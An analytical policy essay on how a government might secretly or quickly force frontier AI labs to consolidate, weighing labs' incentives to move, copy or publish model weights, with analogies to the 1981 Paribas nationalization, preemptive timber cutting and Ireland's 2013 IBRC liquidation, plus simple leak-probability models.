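# Secrecy and speed in preparing a forced consolidation of AI labs

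## What would forced consolidation of AI labs involve, and why does warning matter?

Forced consolidation of AI labs means a government putting several of its leading AI companies under one supervised entity by merging them, nationalizing them or transferring control in some other way. These companies, often called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No government has yet done this. Some people support the idea partly because models sold to write software may also help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or military planning, and partly because competing labs have reasons to hurry. A single supervised project could, in principle, slow down without losing to a domestic competitor.

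A government that wants to force AI labs to consolidate has to decide how much to tell them beforehand. This decision is unusually hard because a lab's most valuable property is easy to copy. A frontier lab's main asset is a file containing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computer hardware can run the model. A lab that is warned can send a copy elsewhere before the government takes control, whereas a mining company can't move its mine. But a government that keeps its plan secret from the labs usually has to keep it secret from voters, legislators and judges too.

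### What a government might actually do

People tend to use "nationalization" for four different arrangements. In a compelled merger, the government orders the labs to combine into one company, and their old owners share ownership of it. In outright nationalization, the state becomes the owner, normally in return for compensation. In a conservatorship, the owners keep their shares, but a state-appointed manager runs the firm. Under operational control without ownership, shareholders and managers stay in place, and officials decide only the matters they care about, such as who may see the weights or when a model may go on sale.

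A government could do any of these to a single lab. The result is a consolidation when several labs answer to the same supervised entity.

Operational control of AI labs may amount to most of what forced consolidation involves. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, identifies the central questions as who has custody of a frontier model, who may use it and who approves its release. A government could settle all of these well before it formally seized a company, which is the most extreme of a wide range of measures.

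### Preemptive moves and the notice window

A preemptive move is anything a lab does to escape or weaken a consolidation it expects. The lab can race ahead, training a stronger model early to improve its bargaining position. It can move its weights, staff or legal home to a country whose government will leave it alone. Or it can release the weights to the public, after which nobody can recall them and the government can no longer gain exclusive control of them.

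The number of these moves a lab can make depends on the notice window, which is the time between when the lab learns of a consolidation and when the government has effective control. Suppose a lab's lawyers hear a rumor of the plan on March 1, the president signs the order on March 10, and federal technicians take over the last account that can copy the weights on March 14. The window is thirteen days. It starts with the rumor, before any official action, and it includes the four days after the signing because a signed order does not stop anyone from copying a file.

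A lab's response to warning of a forced consolidation matters only if the lab can finish it before the consolidation happens. Relocating research staff or training a new model takes a long time, but posting an existing model online takes very little. This suggests that a government that cuts the warning from a year to a week would prevent the slow responses but still leave time to post the model. Unfortunately, of the three responses, posting the model is the one that no government can reverse.

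### Secrecy and speed are separate choices

Secrecy shortens the window by making it open later, and speed shortens it by making it close sooner. Discussions of a takeover often don't distinguish between the two. In the example, the window would have been five days if the lawyers had heard nothing until March 9. It would have been nine days if they had heard on March 1 but the technicians had finished on the day of the signature. Both changes together would have cut it to one day.

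Secrecy and speed also have different drawbacks. Secret preparation excludes people who would object to the plan or notice its flaws. Fast action leaves little time for a court to hear a challenge or for officials to correct a mistake, but it can follow years of public debate.

That gives four combinations. In the secret and fast one, the dawn raid, a few officials plan for months, and then one morning teams arrive at every lab and data center at the same hour. In a secret and slow consolidation, officials would privately settle on a single national lab as the goal and work toward it over several years through defense contracts, security clearances and friendly board appointments, never presenting these as parts of one plan.

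An open and slow consolidation is ordinary legislation, with hearings, votes, lawsuits and a transfer date written into the statute. For an open and fast one, the legislature has to publicly pass an enabling law, which grants a power in advance for use if stated conditions arise. Officials keep only the operational plan secret, including the date, sites, people and order of steps. If the conditions arise, they act within a day.

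The open and fast arrangement makes the notice window less clear, because publishing the power gives labs some warning even while the date stays secret. Once the law passes, every lab knows that a takeover is possible, but not whether or when it will come. A lab that thinks a takeover is likely may start moving at once. How much warning the law gives depends on how seriously the labs take it.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

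In the United States, most of the activity is open and slow. On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the country's largest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in stock. The stock would go into a public fund run by a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, which would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to any firm with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, and judges the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

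Sanders's bill would come close to forced consolidation. The labs would remain separate firms and could keep competing, but the same supervised shareholder would own half of each. The bill gives companies much more warning than a raid would. Sanders previewed it in a newspaper op-ed earlier that month, before he had given a size threshold or said how the government would govern its shares, and companies would then have had the whole legislative process to react. His drafters evidently considered this, since the bill's summary, as Roll Call reported, mentions rules to stop companies from moving offshore to avoid the tax. Those rules would not by themselves stop a lab from racing or releasing its weights.

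President Trump also likes some version of the idea. He told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", and Reuters columnist Mike Dolan cited a report that officials and AI companies had held preliminary talks about the companies voluntarily giving up shares. In July, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed handing over 5%. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its own shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholder approval. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, as The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) explains, so the gift would give the government no vote.

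These holdings are small compared with Sanders's half, and a 5% shareholder does not run a company. They matter more as evidence of how quickly a government can obtain a stake. By about December 1 the administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is a 10% holding in the chipmaker Intel. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign in August 2025, and within days he announced that Intel had agreed to give the government the stake. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the administration had built this portfolio without congressional approval. The Intel deal falls short of a forced transfer because the company agreed to it, but it is hard to call the agreement fully voluntary when the president had just demanded the chief executive's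 resignation.

On safety, as opposed to ownership, the White House has relied on promises. On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, outside auditors who check them again, and an independent board committee that reads the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, though its text allows for the measures to become law later. The companies had deadlines after a meeting on December 3, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord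 on Thursday*. They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report. The report is due around February 1, 2027 if that period began with the announcement on October 4, or in late February if it began with the first meeting, in the last week of October. The task force's topics include cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under its reported charter, it would also consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, which is a much smaller step than merging the labs. Its members seem to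 disagree even about steps far short of a merger. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes one camp working on reviewing models before release and another that fears any slowdown.

The labs have asked for more regulation than the White House offers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block training runs or releases, and that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation. A government that could stop any lab's training would have much operational control over all of them without owning any. These requests are some evidence against the view that the labs are trying to escape state control, but a company may welcome a rule that binds its rivals equally and still fight to avoid being absorbed.

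The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026), and a draft Senate bill names it as a possibility. But no published US plan to merge the labs had surfaced by early December 2026. This is decent evidence that nobody is preparing a merger openly, but it is weak evidence against secret preparation, which would look the same from outside as no preparation.

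### One project, or many small steps

How much this matters depends on what kind of takeover is coming, if any. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single large project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to advance so fast, and to matter so much militarily, that the US government would be running some form of AI project, comparable to the Manhattan Project, by 2027 or 2028. He thought the labs might join more or less voluntarily, through contracts or a joint venture. Even so, on this view control would change hands at a fairly definite point, so a lab that learned of it early could act before it happened.

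Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, instead expects what it calls soft nationalization, in which the government adds controls one after another as its worries grow. The group argues that a state can meet its national security goals without owning the labs, and that ownership would be very hard to get. Private investors have put more than a trillion dollars into the industry, and some labs are deeply integrated into larger companies like Google.

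The Cairo Review describes a sequence of three stages. The first is visibility, in which labs report on their work and let officials test their models. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gets access to training runs and a say over risky releases. The third is operational integration, which involves classified development, secure facilities, and state priority over hardware. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if the government finds these stages inadequate or a crisis occurs. The events of 2026 fit this sequence better than Aschenbrenner's. In June, an executive order rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for officials to see models before release. That month the government also temporarily restricted one Anthropic model, which looked like an early, improvised piece of the second stage.

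If control does grow gradually in this way, surprise matters much less. A lab has little reason to leave the country or give away its main asset, the model weights, over one new reporting duty or the next. By the time the government wants the weights, its staff may already work in the building where the lab keeps them.

Critics of the gradual view reply that lawyers and accountants would find a way around the obstacles if officials came to believe that a lab was about to build something that could decide a war. The Cairo Review leaves room for this, listing four developments that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Military dependence tends to build up over time, but the other three could happen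 within a week. A government that had planned on years of small steps would then have to choose quickly between secrecy and warning.

The gradual path also gives labs warning, because its early steps are public. If a lab's managers conclude from those steps that a takeover is coming, their best time to act is near the beginning, while they still fully control the weights.

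## How does advance warning change what a lab does?

A lab that expects a takeover will weigh the downsides of acting first against the loss it would avoid. Economists have long studied the same choice for people facing a capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth. In theory, a levy that surprises people raises money without discouraging work or thrift, because they can't undo their past saving. But people who see it coming can spend their wealth, hide it or send it abroad.

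### Why labs might not believe a promise

The government could try to remedy this by promising never to impose a levy, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why such promises often fail. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses, but would pay for dams to protect any that were built. Even if the government announces that it will never build the dams, people who understand its priorities will build houses anyway, because they know that the army engineers will build the dams once the houses are standing.

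Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when the government announces it stops being best once people have acted on it. In the two-period version, the government chooses its second-period policy by treating people's first-period decisions as fixed, even though people based those decisions on the policy they expected. A government that ignores this link ends up worse off, by its own standards, than one that could bind itself in advance. Kydland and Prescott reach this result even though they assume that the government has agreed aims and understands the effects of its policies. The Nobel Prize (2004) summary of their work lists tax rates among the policies with this problem, and they later extended the argument to taxation.

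Kydland and Prescott did not write about AI, but the pattern they described applies here too. While a powerful model is still only a plan, a government wants private investors to pay for it, so it has a reason to promise that they can keep the model. Once the model exists, the investors have spent their money and the government has less reason to keep its promise. A lab's managers can work this out without any leak. They don't need to predict the government perfectly, because Kydland and Prescott's result holds even when prediction is only partial. Secrecy can therefore hide the date of a consolidation, and even the existence of a plan, but not the government's motive.

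Keen (2013), writing for the International Monetary Fund, notes that capital levies have rarely raised much revenue, because long public debate and capital flight came first. He cites the economist Barry Eichengreen, who found only one success, in Japan after the Second World War. According to O'Donovan's *One-off wealth taxes* (2021), Eichengreen's 1989 study has been particularly influential among policymakers. The Japanese case probably doesn't help a democracy much, because Japan was then under Allied occupation and its wealthy had few ways to get their money out.

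### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that a consolidation would cost a lab 100, that moving its assets out of reach would cost 20 and take three months, and that its managers look 24 months ahead. If the government publishes a takeover date twelve months away, the lab moves its assets, paying 20 to avoid losing 100. It could wait up to nine months before starting. With one month's notice, it couldn't finish in time and would lose the 100 on top of the 20, so it leaves its assets where they are.

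If the government keeps the date secret, the lab has to act on suspicion. Let *p* be the managers' estimate of the chance that the takeover comes in any given month if it hasn't come already. A lab that starts moving today is still caught if the takeover comes in the first three months. It escapes a takeover that comes in months 4 to 24, which has probability (1 − *p*)³ − (1 − *p*)²⁴. Multiplying this probability by 100 gives the loss the lab can expect to avoid.

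| Believed chance of takeover per month | Chance within two years | Expected saving from moving | Saving minus the cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% | 10 | −10 |
| 1.1% | 23% | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 71% | 57 | +37 |

The lab stays when the monthly risk of a takeover is 0.5% and moves when it is 5%. The threshold is about 1.1% a month, which adds up to nearly one chance in four over two years. A lab may therefore prepare for a takeover without thinking one is likely.

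Secrecy therefore helps the government only while suspicion is low. Labs act on what they believe, so labs that believed in a 5% monthly risk would move even if the government had no plan. A leak, a hostile speech or a seizure in another industry could each push a lab over the threshold.

The threshold also depends a lot on the move's cost and speed. If a lab could copy its weights abroad almost instantly at a cost of 5, doing so would be worthwhile even if it believed the risk was only 0.2% a month. A move that costs 20 and takes a year is worthwhile only if the lab believes the risk is between about 2.7% and 10% a month. At lower risks the move isn't worth its cost, and at higher risks the lab expects the government to arrive before it has finished, so it looks for faster moves instead.

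The government can also penalize the move, for example through a standstill order, which temporarily bans a company from moving its assets. If penalties raised the cost of the three-month move from 20 to 50, the threshold would rise from 1.1% to about 3.9% a month.

These numbers are based on an example in which the lab never tries to negotiate and escapes either the whole loss or none of it. This simplification matters because real companies do negotiate and often save only part of what they own.

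### A bank that moved its assets first

France gave its companies plenty of warning in 1981. The Socialists came to power in May with a large nationalization program, and on September 17 they presented a bill covering five industrial groups, 36 banks and two financial companies, including Paribas, the country's biggest investment bank. The law is dated February 11, 1982, almost five months after the bill and nine months after the election.

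Pierre Moussa, the chairman of Paribas, first tried to bargain with the government. He had friends among the new ministers, and *An unacceptable face* (White, 1981) describes him as confident of a compromise in which the state would take the French business and leave the foreign one alone. *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal* (Brooks, 1981) reports that he proposed moving the international holdings into a separate company in which the state would own just 20%. He argued that foreign clients would desert a state bank. The president of Becker, a New York investment bank in which Paribas held a stake, agreed, saying, "You don't take a foreign state as a partner, you do business with it" (Multinational Monitor, 1981).

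The bill included all of Paribas anyway. By then, according to Brooks, Moussa had apparently planned how to get around it. He transferred almost $200 million of the group's international assets from the French parent to its Swiss subsidiary, and shifted ownership of that subsidiary from the parent to other companies in the group. In October a Swiss company called Pargesa, acting for a consortium that included Becker, offered $420 million for the Swiss subsidiary. The finance minister made Moussa announce that Paribas opposed the bid, but Pargesa still bought 60% of the subsidiary, which accounted for nearly 40% of Paribas's international holdings. White reports that a Brussels affiliate also escaped, and that the government then nearly sequestrated Paribas to keep the rest.

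The Swiss sale kept the assets out of the state's hands, but it harmed the people who carried it out. Moussa resigned on October 21, after his own board disowned him. The government could not show that the sale was illegal, so it prosecuted him over older currency violations at the bank. A court acquitted him in 1984 but convicted three of his officers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*.

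In a motion, *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*, the Communist senators Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues (1981) accused the right of slowing parliament with procedural maneuvers to give big business time for such schemes. Opponents did propose more than 1,000 amendments, but the dates don't support the senators very well. The Swiss bid came within about six weeks of the bill. Even if parliament had passed the law in half the time, it would have taken effect around the end of November, which was still too late. To catch the Swiss subsidiary, the government would have needed a law that froze ownership on or near the day the bill appeared.

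Other companies used the same months to make deals. A French Senate report from November 1981 records that Marcel Dassault gave the state 26% of his aircraft company, which raised the state's stake to 51%. Matra, an arms and electronics group, put its media holdings into a separate firm and then signed an agreement for the state to take 51% of the company. That is quite close to what Moussa had asked for. Warning gives a company time to negotiate as well as to flee. Moussa fled only after his negotiations failed, though he seems to have prepared for both at once.

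The escape also did less damage than people had feared. Another French Senate report, from 1984, concluded that nationalization did not seem to have compromised Paribas's international business. The Senate had no wish to flatter the policy, since it had voted 184 to 109 that parts of the bill were unconstitutional (French Senate, 1982).

Losing exclusive control of a lab's weights would hurt a state more than losing a bank's subsidiary hurt France. When Pargesa bought the bank's Swiss subsidiary, France lost that business but kept the others. If a lab copied its weights abroad, the state would still get a working model, but it would lose exclusive control of it, which may have been the whole reason for the takeover.

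### Landowners who acted on suspicion

Paribas knew that a takeover was coming, but a lab facing a secret plan would have to guess. Some of the best evidence about how owners behave when they have to guess comes from pine forests in North Carolina.

Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner may not damage the habitat of a protected species that lives on the land, but may cut down the trees if the species hasn't arrived yet. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected bird, nests in old pines and can travel up to about 15 miles to find a new home. Providing habitat for one colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber, so an owner with woodpeckers nearby has a reason to cut before any move in.

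Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners did this. Their theory uses the same kind of rule as the worked example. An owner cuts early if the chance of coming under the restrictions, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the cost of cutting too soon. They used data on 1,199 privately owned forest plots that government surveyors had visited in the mid-1980s and again around 1990. They measured each plot's risk of restrictions by counting the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles. They then estimated how this risk affected the chance of cutting, controlling for tree age, timber value, site quality and type of owner.

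A 50-year-old stand with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had an estimated 44.1% chance of being cut during the period. With 171 colonies within 15 miles, which was typical of the area with the most woodpeckers, the chance was 50.9%. Owners in that area also cut their trees about three years younger than owners with only a few colonies nearby. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a small number of owners changed their plans drastically than that everyone cut slightly early. Ben Cone, for example, went from cutting his trees at 80 years to cutting them at 40.

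These effects are modest. Lueck and Michael estimate that preemptive cutting removed between about 5,100 and 15,100 acres of suitable forest, out of 961,000 in the southern coastal plain. Most owners near woodpeckers did what they would have done anyway. One measure, the number of colonies within 5 miles, also had no statistically significant effect. Lueck and Michael suggest that some plots near colonies may already have been under restrictions that kept their owners from cutting.

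In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang also found that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were especially likely to cut. But Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of preemptive cutting in data from the 1990s. By then the government had eased the rules. In 1992 it drafted guidelines that halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and from 1995 it let owners protect an agreed number of birds in return for a promise of no further restrictions. The drop in cutting may have happened because owners had less to lose, although other things changed in those years too.

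Public announcements seem to have had a much larger effect than background suspicion. In early 1999 North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Landowners responded by draining 15 to 20 times as much within a few months as they did in a normal year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, a town in the same state, applying to clear their lots as soon as the wildlife agency told them it was mapping woodpecker habitat, before it had proposed anything.

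A tendency that changes what a few landowners in a hundred do is a small problem for woodpecker policy, because it takes a large share of landowners to destroy a forest. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and a single lab could put its weights beyond recall. Even one lab that behaves like Ben Cone might therefore be too many for a government that wants sole control of the most capable models.

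Technology companies react to expected rules as well. News outlets have widely reported that Chinese firms bought extra AI chips and memory before US export controls on them took effect. Buying early is easy because the controls stop future sales but don't affect earlier purchases. It is hard to say how much of this buying was stockpiling, since the firms would have wanted more chips every year even without controls. A lab that expected to lose access to hardware in a consolidation could similarly train its next model early.

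### What a lab could finish in time

A lab could copy its weights in less than an hour. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Labs restrict who can copy their weights, but they designed those restrictions to stop thieves and careless employees. The restrictions would be much less effective against a chief executive who had decided to send a copy abroad.

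A few researchers could fly to another country within days, but moving a working team, with visas, families and managers, would probably take months. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, points out that researchers can change employers very easily because California has no non-compete agreements. However, jhallard adds that a good team depends on particular combinations of people, and that Meta hired leading researchers at enormous salaries without regaining its place among the top labs.

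Hardware takes even longer to relocate. A lab would not ship a whole data center overseas in a hurry, so it would have to rent or build one there. According to jhallard, new chip orders take months or years to arrive, while a company with the right skills can put existing capacity to use within weeks of taking it over.

If a lab has time only to copy its weights, how much it gains depends on its goals. Models lose their value quickly; jhallard estimates that one the government took over would fall behind the best private models within a quarter. A copy sent abroad would fall behind just as fast. Owners who wanted to stay in business would also need the staff and hardware.

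Publishing the weights does even less for the owners, since it gives away what they were trying to keep. In the worked example, a successful move saves the lab 100, while publication might save its shareholders nothing. There is therefore good reason to doubt that a lab interested only in money would publish, except perhaps as a threat. But jhallard describes many of the most important researchers as already rich and more interested in the mission than in another million dollars. Someone who thought it dangerous for one government to have sole control of a model might publish it on principle, and the financial loss would not deter them much.

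### How much suspicion there is already

Talk of nationalization spread through the industry early in 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to change Anthropic's terms of service. It then designated the company a supply chain risk.

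Futurism collected some of the reactions. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, said nationalization would follow if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Palantir doesn't train frontier models, but Elon Musk, whose company xAI does, replied "Good point." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if the government ran the project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said he had thought about nationalization, but it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

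These remarks are hard to turn into a probability. "Not super likely" could mean 5% over two years, well below the threshold in the worked example, or 30%, which is above it. Altman's comment that a government project might be better also suggests he may not see consolidation as a total loss, and a lab with less to lose would have to think a takeover more likely before it acted. Executives also have reasons to misrepresent their expectations in public. For example, an executive planning to move assets abroad would be unlikely to announce that he expected a takeover. Anyone who believed Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project by 2027 or 2028 would be far above the threshold, provided they also expected to lose by it.

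Futurism reports what these executives said but describes no lab moving or publishing anything to escape. The case that labs would do so rests on analogy with banks and landowners and on the incentives in the worked example, rather than on a known instance. Outsiders might not recognize an instance, because AI companies open foreign offices, rent foreign data centers and publish weights for ordinary commercial reasons, and a preemptive move could look the same. Similarly, Moussa's transfers became known only when Pargesa made its offer.

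## How long could a consolidation plan stay secret?

Secrecy shortens the notice window only until the plan leaks. A president could decide on a consolidation alone, but carrying it out would take many people, any of whom could reveal the plan by accident or on purpose.

### Who would have to know

No government has published such a plan, so we can only infer who would be involved from the work it would require. White House lawyers would need to find a legal basis for the order, and agency lawyers would need to prepare for lawsuits that might come within hours. If the president left these lawyers out, a judge could block the takeover on its first day. Many government lawyers come from firms that represent technology companies and expect to return to those firms.

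The Department of War would probably guard the sites and use the models. The Commerce Department administers export controls on chips, and some of its staff know how the labs work because they test frontier models. Both departments talk to the labs every week, which makes their knowledge useful but also means a careless question from one of their officials could give the plan away.

Cloud companies would be even harder to involve without a leak. The labs keep many of their weights on rented machines, and a cloud company's engineers could cut off a lab's access much faster than federal technicians unfamiliar with the system. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google owns DeepMind. Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips, has also invested in several labs. The government could surprise the suppliers along with the labs, but it would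 then have to work out the accounts and passwords on the day, which would lengthen the delay between revealing the plan and gaining control of the systems.

Somebody would also have to run the merged entity. Hardly anyone who hasn't worked at a frontier lab knows how to train a frontier model, so the best candidates would have friends, and often shares, at the companies involved. Congressional leaders are the easiest group to leave out of the planning, unless the plan needs new money or a new law.

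As a guess, fifty people could do the early planning, and the total could easily reach two hundred once suppliers and future managers joined.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose each person who knows about the plan has the same small chance of leaking it at any moment, whatever the others do. If *N* people know and each leaks at a rate of *r* per year, the probability of at least one leak within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rNt*).

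If each person had a 1% chance per year of leaking the plan, an illustrative rate, there would be about a 12% chance of a leak among fifty people over three months. Among two hundred people over six months, the chance would be about 63%. The larger group would average one leak, but the chance of any leak is below 100% because sometimes there would be more than one and sometimes none.

The risk of a leak depends on the number of people who know about the plan multiplied by how long they know, so bringing people in late reduces it. If ten people planned for a year and another 190 joined for the last two weeks, the chance of a leak would be about 16%, compared with 86% if all two hundred had known for the whole year. But the latecomers would include most of the people able to spot a practical mistake, and they would have only two weeks to do so.

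The average leak rate can also hide large differences between planners. The fifty planners would have the same 12% risk if 49 of them never talked and the last had a leak rate of 50% a year. A government might therefore gain very little from keeping its group small if one member had close friends at a lab.

### Where could a leak rate come from?

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how fast secrets leak. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or an invented climate crisis would have involved too many people to stay hidden. For three real scandals, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then, and worked backwards to a minimum leak rate.

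| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly leak rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At these rates, two hundred people trying to keep a plan secret for six months would face a leak risk between 0.04% and 2.4%, compared with 63% at the illustrative rate. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on *r*, and Grimes's values for it are rough. He chose large head counts so that his estimates would favor the conspirators. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 of them had known about the program, the estimated rate would have been a hundred times higher.

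Critics soon found a mathematical error as well. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes had used a formula that works only for groups of constant size, and some of his curves showed the chance that a secret had already been exposed falling over time. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, Jonathan Jones, posting as nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His main conclusions rested on the results for groups of constant size, which the error did not affect.

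The correction didn't satisfy everyone. Martin Robbins, in the same thread, objected that nobody could get a general leak rate from three cases when one was more than fifty times the others. The economist Richard Tol also thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that there had been no estimates at all before Grimes's. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* adds that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, not those that had been kept. Grimes had conceded that this might inflate his rates, but he expected his generous estimates of how many people knew each secret to more than make up for it.

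His formula also differs from the simple model, mainly at high rates. It uses the chance that at least one person leaks within a year as the group's failure rate, which can never exceed 1. A secret shared by a million people would then have a 37% chance of lasting a year, which is hard to believe. With *r* at 1%, his formula puts the chance of a leak at about 9% and 35% for the two examples above, instead of 12% and 63%.

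Even a perfect estimate based on the NSA case might not apply to economic policy in Washington. NSA staff hold security clearances, work in closed buildings and risk prison if they talk. An official planning a merger of companies may face no more than dismissal, and talks to industry as part of the job. An investor could also make a fortune from the information, which was not true of the Tuskegee study. Officials who dislike an economic plan often leak it to stop it, while the people in Grimes's cases mostly had reason to fear exposure themselves.

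A government could reduce some of this risk by classifying the plan, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project in wartime. Economic secrets also sometimes hold, as India's did before its 2016 demonetization. In Ireland, a small group in the finance department planned for an exit from the euro, and The Journal's *Revealed* reports that the department's former head, Kevin Cardiff, used to deny that this work existed. The public learned of it from him at an official inquiry. A leak rate well above Grimes's still seems likely for a plan that involves the labs' own investors and former staff, but 1% is an illustration and could easily be several times too high or too low.

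### How Ireland's plan leaked

The same finance department had less luck keeping a bigger plan secret. The Irish Bank Resolution Corporation (IBRC) was a state-owned company holding what remained of two failed lenders, Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide. The state had propped them up with promissory notes (IOUs) and had to pay about €3.1 billion on them every March. The government wanted to liquidate IBRC and exchange the notes for bonds that would fall due decades later. The plan needed the agreement of the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt, so people there had to know about it.

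From September 2012, officials had a contingency plan in case of a leak, as The Irish Times' *When news of the liquidation broke, Noonan knew he had to act* recounts. They drafted a 58-page bill and kept it ready for months. On October 12 they approached the accounting firm KPMG about running the liquidation, according to a parliamentary reply reproduced by the blogger namawinelake (2013) in *Discussions between Noonan and KPMG about the special liquidation of IBRC began*. They held no tender, since advertising the job would have revealed the plan. They told nobody at IBRC, including its chairman, Alan Dukes. Michael Noonan, the finance minister, later said there had been several leak scares before the real leak.

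Just before 4 p.m. on February 6, 2013, Reuters and Bloomberg each called the finance department, asking it to confirm that Ireland would liquidate the bank. The government could not deny it. Within 15 minutes, a KPMG team was at the bank's headquarters, telling Dukes and his board to give up control.

Passing the law took all night. The president had to sign it and flew back from an official visit to Italy on a government jet. The Journal reported that the opposition still had no copy of the bill five minutes before the Dáil, the lower house, was due to sit. The debate began after midnight. Deputies got 15 minutes for the detailed stage, the chair refused amendments as too late, and the bill passed by 113 votes to 35 just before 3 a.m. The upper house approved it before 6 a.m. and the president signed it shortly after 7 a.m., about 15 hours after the phone calls.

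### What the ready draft saved, and what the haste cost

Noonan wanted to protect assets worth €12 billion or more. He told the Dáil he feared that somebody with a commercial interest would go to court in Dublin or London in the morning to stop him (Houses of the Oireachtas, *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Bill 2013*, 2013). A government that started drafting at 4 p.m. could hardly have had a 58-page law by morning. But Noonan also said he knew of no specific threat, so nobody can say how much the speed saved.

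Noonan closed the notice window with an existing power rather than the new law. He said that he had secured the assets that afternoon under the earlier Anglo Irish Bank legislation. The bill then let him liquidate the bank and halt lawsuits against it. This suggests that a draft bill would be useful to a government planning to take over AI labs mainly as a second step. To take control in the first quarter of an hour, the government would need a power already in force and people waiting nearby.

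Some of the resulting problems reached court within weeks. The Act immediately stayed proceedings against the bank without making clear whether judges could lift the stay, and the High Court had to rule in March that they could. The Irish Times' *Actions against IBRC can proceed, High Court says* reports that about a third of the cases in Ireland's Commercial Court were against IBRC. During the 15-minute stage, a deputy, Mattie McGrath, had tried to propose an amendment letting existing cases continue, but Noonan assured him that he didn't need one. According to the Irish Examiner's *Sean Quinn case*, one judge could not get a copy of the Act from parliament's website, and the bank's barrister had no instructions from the liquidators.

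The opposition politician Pearse Doherty said the staff, all of whom lost their jobs under the Act, heard the news through Bloomberg. Noonan (2013), in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Bill 2013 Second Stage Speech*, regretted the abruptness and said the liquidators expected to rehire most of them.

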